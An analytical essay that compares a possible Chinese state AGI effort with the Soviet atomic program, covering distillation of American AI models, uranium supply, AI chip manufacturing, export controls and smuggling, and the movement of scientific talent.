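Distillation also helps a developer get more out of a limited supply of chips, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters. The American company pays for the computing needed to work out a difficult answer, and the Chinese developer can train on that answer many times. But Lambert says researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, for reasons that are hard to predict.

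### How much of China's progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. The advisory infers from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of Chinese AI. That inference is weak, because a company can spend heavily on something that contributes only part of its results. In April a White House memo had made a weaker claim, warning that distilled products could appear comparable "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

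The timing does not fit the official claim very well either. SCSP reproduces an Epoch AI index that combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. It then grew to about 9 by November 2025, while the agencies say the campaigns were fully under way. More recently, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. So most of the narrowing came before any campaign Anthropic has described. Chinese developers could have distilled earlier American models in 2023 and 2024 without anyone keeping count. SCSP also cautions that the index cannot separate distillation from independent progress.

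Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, describes a Chinese-led study in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max, under adversarial prompting, identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. This suggests that the training data included text from those American models, but the developers may not have put it there on purpose, since the internet is full of chatbot conversations. Cheung is highly critical of the Chinese laboratories but still concludes that the role of distillation is "not decisive".

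The best technical argument that distillation plays a limited role concerns reinforcement learning. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At that stage the model learns from its own attempts, and another model's attempts are a poor substitute because the student might never have produced them and they do not expose its mistakes. Lambert adds that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid using that compute by buying text from a rival.

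DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model can learn to reason without the head start. It trained one version by reinforcement learning alone, directly after the first stage. That version was less efficient and behaved somewhat oddly, but it worked. Millidge points out that developers could also train a model on its own best answers, or pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American companies already pay theirs. Zyphra itself prefers to distil from other models because experts are slow and expensive.

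Distillation still matters. A model that never solves a task gets no useful score, so a good starting point can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all on the hardest problems. The teacher can also supply the tasks and the grading, which Millidge and Lambert mostly don't discuss. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used Claude to grade a live training run, because its access was scattered across so many accounts. Using Claude to write tasks in advance would be easier, and good tasks are among the scarcest inputs to reinforcement learning.

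Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, sees distillation as a way to make up for missing data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay professionals to produce training material. Xu argues that this most affects independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax, while laboratories inside large technology companies can draw on data from the rest of the business. When Xu wrote, Anthropic had publicly named only independent companies. The later letter attributed by far the largest campaign to Alibaba, one of the biggest technology companies in China. Either data from shopping and payments is no substitute for examples of an agent writing software, or large companies distil because it is cheap rather than necessary.

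The most careful estimate, from Epoch AI, is that distillation could let a developer approach the general abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The saving is much greater for a narrow skill. On one mathematics benchmark, distilled models matched models that had used hundreds of times more compute in the first stage of training, while on science questions the saving was only several-fold. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and part of it comes from companies distilling their own models, with access that an outsider wouldn't have.

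DeepSeek is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that distillation explains most of China's progress. Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it, which Lambert considers negligible, yet DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models. Sokhansanj draws the same contrast. DeepSeek may have relied on OpenAI's models instead, which Anthropic could not observe. DeepSeek has also published new designs, including a more efficient way for a model to process long texts, and Fudan University rightly notes that a company cannot get such designs from another model's answers.

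On this evidence, distillation has probably saved Chinese companies some compute and months of work on particular skills, especially agentic coding. It is unlikely to be the main reason they are close to the frontier. If American companies cut off access completely, Xu expects a temporary setback, mostly for the independent companies. That seems more plausible than a collapse.

### Distillation and atomic spying

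Klaus Fuchs went to prison for passing on secrets, but a developer that distils a rival's model may have broken only a contract, as Toner described it to the US Senate. Sokhansanj finds that copyright, patent and trade secret law are all poorly suited to distillation, because the distiller receives only answers that any customer could get. The distiller is more exposed to prosecution for how it gains access, since using false identities to get back in after the provider has closed an account could violate American computer fraud law.

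Distillation is not clearly a crime, so Chinese developers don't need to hide it from their own staff and mostly avoid the secrecy that made the Soviet theft less efficient. Kurchatov had to present stolen results as his own ideas, and his colleagues repeated the work partly because they could not see the documents. By contrast, the Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers described the method in a paper, and any engineer in a company that distils can work with the data directly.

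The American side, however, sees much more than it did in the 1940s. Los Alamos did not know that its designs were leaving, whereas Anthropic supplies every answer itself and watched MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. A distiller's questions also show the rival which skills the distiller's own model lacks. That would be awkward for a secret state AGI project, which might have to send its questions through private companies or use data those companies had already collected.

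The supplier can also tamper with the answers. Beria feared that the Cambridge spies' reports were a trap, and the three US agencies recommend that companies set a trap for suspected distillers by subtly altering their responses. According to the agencies, Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect this. Such checks are easy for code, which either works or fails, and much harder for advice or judgment.

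A coercive state also has a political reason to inspect what it buys. An American model will discuss dissidents and Communist Party leaders in ways that Chinese law does not allow, a problem Soviet engineers did not have with reactor drawings. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about these subjects, probably to train its own models to avoid them.

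Distillation transfers far more text than the spies did. At four bytes per token, 58 billion tokens take up about 230 gigabytes, some 9,000 times as much as the 10,000 typed pages that reached Moscow. But those pages described how the Americans had made plutonium and built the bomb, while the exchanges with Claude contain only examples of what the finished model does, and nothing about how Anthropic trained it. Distillation therefore works well for acquiring skills that nobody has managed to write down, but it teaches a rival little about how to build the next model.

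For that reason, a distiller depends on the leader more than the Soviet Union did. One description of the implosion bomb was enough to build a working weapon, and the weapon kept working after Fuchs's arrest. A company that wants to keep up through distillation needs access to each new model, which is why MiniMax switched so quickly, and the leader can refuse that access. In June 2026, after the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, Anthropic temporarily disabled them for everyone. A developer can also prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it for internal use, though it then gives up the revenue. A distilled model still keeps the capabilities it has already gained. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that this gives its owner a better starting point for developing the next generation, especially once AI systems do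 much of the research.

A student model can surpass its teacher when its developer selects the best answers, adds reinforcement learning or has better ideas of its own. Lambert believes this has already happened inside Anthropic, where a smaller Claude model that had learned from a larger one was for a time the company's best. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, but this would be true only of a developer that did nothing else.

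The Soviet physicists also went beyond what they had copied, first with their own atomic bomb design and then with Sakharov's hydrogen bomb. They could do this because they had kept a group working on original designs while others copied. The Shanghai researchers warned in their paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

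## Uranium then and computing power now

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get the uranium for the crash program Stalin had just ordered. A Chinese state AGI project would face a similar shortage of compute, because the United States restricts sales of the best AI chips. The Soviet Union got the uranium it needed within a few years. Whether a modern state could do the same with chips depends on how similar obtaining chips is to obtaining ore.

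### How the Soviet Union found its uranium

Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Soviets knew of some deposits in Central Asia but had not developed them, and that the mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia would not produce much. The neglect went back decades. According to Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters*, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and his pupils had to lobby the state for money, prospect for radioactive minerals, and create demand for them, all on top of their usual research.

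In May 1945 a Soviet mission went to Germany to examine what was left of the German bomb project. Two physicists on the mission, Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt, which gave the Soviet program its first relief from the uranium shortage. Khariton later said that, according to Kurchatov, the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The oxide contained about 85 tons of uranium. Ord puts the American plutonium program's use at about 500 tonnes, so the find was enough to start a small reactor but not to supply a weapons program for long.

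The Americans tried to keep German uranium from the Soviets. At the end of the war, their troops entered an area the Allies had assigned to the Soviet zone and took away 1,000 tons of uranium oxide, which held more uranium than the whole American plutonium program had used. Groves also ordered the bombing of the plant near Berlin that made uranium metal. Soviet intelligence reported these efforts to Moscow, so the Soviets learned how much the Americans valued uranium.

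Groves tried to corner the world market in uranium ore through the Combined Development Trust (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Combined Development Trust*, 2014). In a letter of 3 December 1945, he claimed that the Trust's member countries controlled 97 percent of the output of all countries then producing uranium (Groves, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, 1945). Holloway remembers the claim as 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium, and Ord gives about 90 percent of high-grade ore.

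All these figures cover only known sources, and hardly anyone had a reason to look for more until 1939. Groves's letter also listed large deposits of poorer ore that companies could soon develop, 60 percent of them in South Africa and 40 percent in Sweden. In 1946 the Soviets discovered very large deposits that were unknown when he wrote it. These were in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany, just across the border from Jáchymov. Most of the uranium for the early Soviet program came from Eastern Europe.

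The Soviet government could also put as many people to work on uranium as it liked, and by 1951 half of the program's workforce was mining or prospecting. It could keep mining at a loss, where a private company would have stopped, and it had an occupied territory to mine and labour camps to draw on at home.

Denying the Soviets uranium still delayed them somewhat. If 100 tons of oxide saved them a year, the 1,000 tons that the Americans carried off would presumably have helped too. But Groves seems to have taken control of the existing mines to gain a more lasting advantage. As late as 1948, a year before the first Soviet bomb test, he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skill and scientists to come close to matching the American project.

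### What it takes to make an AI chip

A state cannot find AI chips by prospecting, as it could uranium, because the scarce inputs are the machines and skills that turn abundant silicon into a working processor. The two main parts of an AI chip are the logic die, a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside it and feed it data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the supply of advanced logic, memory and the packaging that joins them, because growing demand has strained all three.

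China has capable chip designers, led by Huawei. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI finds Huawei most competitive in building large systems. Huawei already links 384 chips in one high-speed network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and planned to ship a system of 8,192 by the end of 2026. But traffic in such a large system can get congested, and Huawei has not published figures that would show how well the system works.

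Software is a bigger weakness than chip design. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A coercive state could improve the software faster by making every laboratory use domestic chips, since heavy use exposes the faults, but its AI research would suffer in the meantime.

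Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's logic dies, has to print fine layers in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and costs more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

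A chip factory's output depends heavily on yield, the share of dies that work. If a process leaves D randomly scattered defects per square centimetre, the share of dies without a defect is about e^(−DA), where A is the die's area in square centimetres. Huawei's previous chip used logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 uses dies of about 400, probably to improve the yield. SMIC's defect rate is not public, but at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the smaller die would raise the yield from 26 to 45 percent.

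A state can afford to throw away defective dies, as Stalin could afford expensive ore. But each defective die has also used up time on chipmaking machines that China can't freely buy, so the state can't recover that time by spending more.

Memory is the main constraint on Chinese production. In October 2026, only 20 to 30 percent of the HBM3E (high-bandwidth memory) chips from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, worked, compared with about 70 percent at the Korean company SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report summarized in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). CXMT still planned to begin production within two months. In late November, no Chinese maker yet had large volumes of HBM, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

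Huawei has relied on foreign memory to keep making its AI chips. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory that is easier to get.

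Of these steps, money is likely to help soonest with memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from starting 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Raising the yield from 25 to 70 percent would multiply usable output by another 2.8. Forced labour would do little for chipmaking beyond building factories. A coercive state could instead make rival companies share engineers, direct scarce memory to one chip designer and run factories at a loss. These powers would help a state AGI project but would not give it an extreme ultraviolet machine.

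### American rules at the end of 2026

The United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports. The rule that followed in January, published in the Federal Register, requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, among other conditions.

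Few chips went to China under this arrangement. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. Beijing had also limited H200 imports, so American policy was not the only reason for the low sales.

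Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. They rented computing power from data centres in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026. Quartz (2026) describes suspicions that some also bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for their subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, after Washington announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing rule. On 31 May 2026, the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), clarified that any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence, wherever it is (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

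A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting computing power. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly 760 H100s, fewer than the thousand chips on which a thief could run thousands of copies of a stolen model. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies headquartered in the United States.

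The limit will probably hinder training more than inference. A large training run needs thousands of chips on a fast network, and linked data centres count as one under the rule. A company that only answers users' questions can spread the work over many small, separate sites. This fits a prediction in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the research firm's work, that Chinese laboratories may train at home and run their models abroad. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

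Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would make smaller cloud companies verify their users' identity and location, as *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total compute.

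Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, according to indictments and news reports, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated how many chips dealers inside China were selling, which is possible because the trade is legal there and dealers advertise. The first method gave about 530,000 chips and the second about 700,000. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but both methods relied on some of the same press investigations, and the first depends heavily on a guess that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling.

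Publicly alleged cases of chip diversion alone total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Almost half of that total involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. There is a further hint of diversion in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

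CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from an American think tank, concludes that smuggling has significantly undermined the export controls. By SemiAnalysis's more recent count, restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If each chip drew about 1.4 kilowatts, as an H100 does with its share of the server's power, that would be about a million chips.

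### How much compute China has

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Measured by ownership, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share lower, at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips, at around 3 percent of the world's stock, could account for much of the difference.

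Chinese production adds little to the total. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, which is equivalent to 23 million. Its data centres are also small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

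A state AGI project could concentrate the country's computing power. If smuggled chips were a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, the total was about two million H100-equivalents, or three times what xAI had at the time. A government that took all of it could have given one laboratory as much compute as some of the leading American developers had. But the chips are of several makes, are spread across many sites and already serve hospitals, factories and hundreds of millions of users. To use them for one training run, the government would have to give up much of its AI Plus policy. Still, a national average understates what a determined state could give a single project, much as Soviet national income in 1945 would have been a poor guide to the resources Stalin gave the bomb.

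### Uranium and chips as inputs to control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware. They argue that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect and measure it, suppliers can withhold it, and very few companies can make the best chips. In 1945, Groves could have made nearly the same argument about uranium. The differences between the two inputs mostly favour whoever controls the chips, though there are important exceptions.

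| | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Source of scarcity | few people had looked for ore | few companies can make the chips |
| What outsiders can see | large mines and plants | large data centres |
| Useful life | practically unlimited | a few years at the frontier |
| Substitutes | almost none for a first bomb | weaker chips, slower memory |
| Use at a distance | impossible | possible by renting |
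| Amount needed | roughly fixed for one bomb | rising for the newest models, falling for a given ability |

Large data centres are easy to find. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Horinger partly from satellite pictures and the size of its cooling equipment. Smuggled chips are much harder to detect, which is why the upper estimate of smuggling is more than five times the lower one. Finding a data centre is also not enough to establish its purpose, since the same chips can train a frontier model or recommend videos. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without information about customers. An observer could probably find a state AGI project's very large data centre without learning that the project existed.

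Uranium lasts for billions of years, so once a country has enough for a bomb, a uranium embargo cannot stop it from building that bomb. Chips lose their value much faster. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at that rate and a country with 10 percent of it gets no more chips, its share falls to 4 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two. A country that relies on smuggling therefore has to smuggle in more computing power each year just to keep its share, whereas Khariton's one shipment of uranium oxide had a lasting effect.

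All the substitutes for chips have drawbacks. Huawei's slower memory is better suited to the stage of inference when the model reads a prompt than to the stage when it writes its answer. Linking thousands of weak chips takes more power and more complicated software. Distillation can save compute, but only by copying a model that a rival has already trained. Thorium, which Groves also tried to control, was not a quick substitute for uranium, because turning it into bomb material takes a reactor.

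More efficient enrichment weakened the control of uranium over the long run. Ord says that centrifuges, which small Soviet and American teams got working after the war, were about 50 times more efficient than other enrichment methods. A bomb still needed about the same amount of enriched uranium, so the better method made a bomb more feasible for poorer countries.

Efficiency gains in AI help both the leader and its rivals. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. A country with a seventh of the leader's compute, roughly China's position, could then train a model as good as the leader's about 1.8 years later, but by then the leader would have used the same methods to make a better one. The control would keep the rival behind indefinitely but would not stop it from eventually reaching any particular level. If AGI is such a level, and reaching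 it first does not give the leader a decisive advantage, efficiency gains would eventually defeat the control, as they did with uranium.

Even so, the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, which shows that a large national lead in chips can shrink to a small lead in models. The gap can be this small even if compute is important, because American compute is split among several rival companies, many chips serve customers, and Chinese developers have rented chips abroad and learned from American models.

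### Do the controls hold China back or speed it up?

Supporters of the controls point to how much Huawei would have to improve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, this is true only for chips with Chinese-made HBM, where the 2026 gap is nearly 200-fold. The gap is about 25-fold if chips with foreign and slower memory are included. The Council also calculates, more usefully for policy, that three million H200s exported in a single year would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

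Critics reply that a protected market is what Chinese chipmakers need most. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate the domestic market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. According to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, Huawei brought forward its next Ascend chip in September by three quarters, to early 2027. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* says this claim needs checking. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up but accepts that the controls push work onto Ascend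 chips and that the resulting feedback could improve Huawei's software.

Both effects are real, but the controls probably contributed less to China's drive toward self-sufficiency than critics claim. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, and it restricted imports of the H200 when the United States was willing to sell it. A government that turns away good foreign chips to protect its own industry would want that industry with or without an embargo. American controls make the policy easier to defend at home and harder for Chinese laboratories to resist. But the controls on lithography machines and memory also directly slow the factories that self-sufficiency requires.

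In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030, China would start two million memory wafers a month, 30 percent of them for HBM, and Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. That would be at most 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, and between half and three-quarters of what Nvidia is making in 2026. If the amount of compute in American hands today turned out to be enough for AGI, the controls would have delayed China by about four years, as long as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted.

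## Foreign scientists, open research and the movement of AI talent

A state that is short of chips needs good researchers even more, because better methods can make up for some of the missing compute. Both bomb programs got some of their scientists from abroad. The Americans took in scientists driven out by European dictatorships. The Soviet Union had trained most of its own physicists but took about 200 specialists from Germany after the war.

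### Refugees in the American program

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin for Britain, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew about fission. Enrico Fermi left Italy in 1938, when Mussolini's racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. Szilard had made sure that its graphite was nearly free of boron, which absorbs neutrons. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian, led the team that designed the plutonium reactors at Hanford. At Los Alamos, Hans Bethe, who had lost a university post under the Nazis, ran the theoretical division. Emilio Segrè, a Jewish physicist from Italy, measured the spontaneous fission that ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb.

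The Americans also needed foreigners to tell them how a uranium bomb could work. According to Ord, they went two years without considering a bomb that used fast neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily, but the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. Frisch and Peierls, the two refugees in Birmingham, realized that fast neutrons would solve this problem, and the British sent the resulting MAUD report to Washington. Lyman Briggs, who headed the American committee, filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British program, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Lawrence and Oliphant then pressed the case in Washington. The same report lay unused for a year in Moscow, where no scientist from the British program could go to follow up on it.

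About twenty scientists later went to Los Alamos as the British Mission. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses, and Peierls led a group that calculated how the implosion would proceed. Frisch measured critical masses, and William Penney estimated the damage a bomb would do. The mission also included Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy.

American-born physicists would probably have solved most of these problems eventually. But the first test came only a month before Japan surrendered, so even a short delay would have kept the bomb out of the war.

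### The Leningrad physicists

Most of the leading Soviet bomb scientists came from Leningrad. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Kurchatov worked at Abram Ioffe's Physico-Technical Institute, and that an offshoot of the institute under Nikolai Semyonov studied chemical chain reactions. Khariton and Zeldovich belonged to this circle and were therefore well prepared when news of fission arrived. Ord finds that only the British and Soviet programs definitely worked out for themselves that a bomb needs fast neutrons.

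This school was home-grown but had useful foreign contacts. Khariton took his doctorate at Cambridge in the 1920s, and Pyotr Kapitsa worked there for about twelve years. When Kapitsa visited home in 1934, the Soviet government refused to let him leave. It bought his equipment from Cambridge and built him an institute in Moscow, where he did the work on liquid helium that later won him a Nobel Prize. The country gained a great physicist by detaining him, but he helped little with the bomb because he fell out with Beria.

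The secret police also deprived the Soviet Union of scientists. Fritz Houtermans, a German communist, escaped the Nazis and worked in Kharkov until the police arrested him in 1937. The Soviets handed him over to the Gestapo in 1940, although *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) lists him as still working in the Soviet Union in 1944. In Berlin in 1941, Houtermans worked out that a reactor could make plutonium, more than a year before Kurchatov learned this from spies.

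### What the Germans did, and what they could not do

At the end of the war, according to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, the Soviet Union lacked the scientists and facilities for an adequate program. The shortage seems to have been worse in industry than in physics. In the spring of 1945, about 40 Soviet atomic scientists, some dressed as secret-police colonels, searched Germany for people as well as uranium. Two of them invited Nikolaus Riehl, chief scientist at the Auer company, to Berlin for a few days of discussions, and he spent the next ten years in the Soviet Union. Others went more willingly, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz and the inventor Manfred von Ardenne, who expected a short stay.

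Holloway's figure of about 200 specialists probably leaves out many assistants and prisoners of war. Oleynikov counts almost 300 Germans at von Ardenne's Black Sea institute alone by the late 1940s.

Riehl's job was to make uranium metal pure enough for a reactor. He worked at Elektrostal, near Moscow, with 14 German specialists and equipment stripped from his old company. They began with a slow German purification method. Then Riehl read in the Russian translation of the Smyth Report that the Americans used ether, and by June 1946 two of his colleagues had the ether process ready to run.

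In November 1946 the boron in the finished metal rose to nearly 100 times the limit. Investigators suspected a batch of graphite from a Moscow factory. Riehl remembered that Auer had kept its uranium oxide in a shed that had once held boric acid, and that the secret police had scraped the oxide off the floor along with the dirt. Either explanation may be right, but only someone from Auer could have thought of the shed. In 1949 Riehl became the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour.

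Max Steenbeck, a former Siemens director, got out of a prison camp by writing to the secret police about his scientific background. He worked out the theory of a light centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Gernot Zippe, a prisoner of war with a degree from Vienna, ran the experiments. Their centrifuge was a thin-walled tube that they eventually shortened to 25 centimetres, whereas an earlier Soviet centrifuge had weighed nearly a ton. On 1 March 1948 Steenbeck came back from Moscow with an ultimatum to separate uranium within the month or stop work. The group succeeded on 21 March.

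| Leader | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riehl | uranium metal | fuel for the first Soviet reactors, from 1946 |
| Thiessen, Reichmann | porous barriers for enrichment | factory production from 1949 |
| Steenbeck, Zippe | centrifuges | prototype plant in 1957 |
| Vollmer | heavy water | plant opened in 1952, ran badly, closed in 1962 |
| Pose | reactor using beryllium | beryllium absorbed as many neutrons as it released |

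Of these projects, only Riehl's could have brought the 1949 test forward. Oleynikov estimates that German resources saved up to five years. That seems too high, since Kurchatov thought the captured uranium had saved one year on the first reactor. Oleynikov's estimate also covers captured instruments and electronic parts, so the scientists' own contribution was smaller.

The Soviets kept the German scientists out of bomb design. Beria at first told von Ardenne to build a bomb. Von Ardenne realized that anyone who built one would never return home, so he proposed that he enrich uranium while the Russians made the weapon, and Beria agreed. The closest the Germans came to weapons design was a seminar at which Flerov described the problem of plutonium detonating too early. The authorities also refused, with rare exceptions, to let the Germans publish in Soviet journals.

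Von Ardenne's choice suggests that when a state confines people because of what they know, able people have a reason to avoid learning its most important secrets. Protest was dangerous. In 1948 officials put a fence around the laboratory at Obninsk, where some Germans had come on two-year contracts. Two scientists went on strike, and the state sentenced one of them to 25 years in labour camps.

The Soviets moved many of the Germans to less sensitive work for several years before sending them home, presumably so that their knowledge would go out of date. This failed with Zippe, who returned in 1956 and learned at a conference the following year how advanced his group's results were. He filed for a patent with the consent of a Soviet representative in Vienna, and American scientists then invited him to repeat his experiments in Virginia. Moscow did not protest, because it wanted to hide its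 own use of centrifuges. Oleynikov says Pakistan and Iraq later drew on the design.

### What the journals revealed

Szilard wanted physicists to keep chain reactions secret, but a bad cold delayed him in January 1939. Fermi, Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Joliot-Curie's team refused to keep its work secret, and in April it published a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German physicists met in secret, and the German war office started its own project.

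A single paper could help several countries, as Peierls's paper on critical mass helped both British and Soviet physicists. Peierls wrote in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to publish it.

Szilard had more success with graphite. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi to withhold measurements showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it, and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of.

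But a halt in publication could also reveal a secret project. Flerov wrote his letter to Stalin in 1942 after looking in foreign journals for responses to his discovery of spontaneous fission. He found none, and the leading scientists in the field had stopped publishing, which convinced him that the Americans were working on a bomb. A government that wants to hide a project would do better to keep its scientists publishing on something harmless.

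### Where AI researchers train and work

The best-known figures on AI talent come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* and the study before it. MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth to a quarter of submissions. It used the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. The Economist applied the same method to 600 randomly chosen papers from 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors.

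| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | about a third | 58% | 68% |

China keeps many of its own graduates but attracts few researchers educated elsewhere. If half of all authors have a Chinese first degree and 68 percent of those work in China, that group makes up 34 percent of all authors. Chinese institutions employ 37 percent of all authors, so roughly nine in ten of the authors they employ took their first degree in China. In the United States, about 35 percent of authors have a Chinese first degree, as many as have an American one. American AI research therefore resembles Los Alamos in its reliance on scientists from abroad, while Chinese AI research relies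 mostly on people educated at home, as the Leningrad school did.

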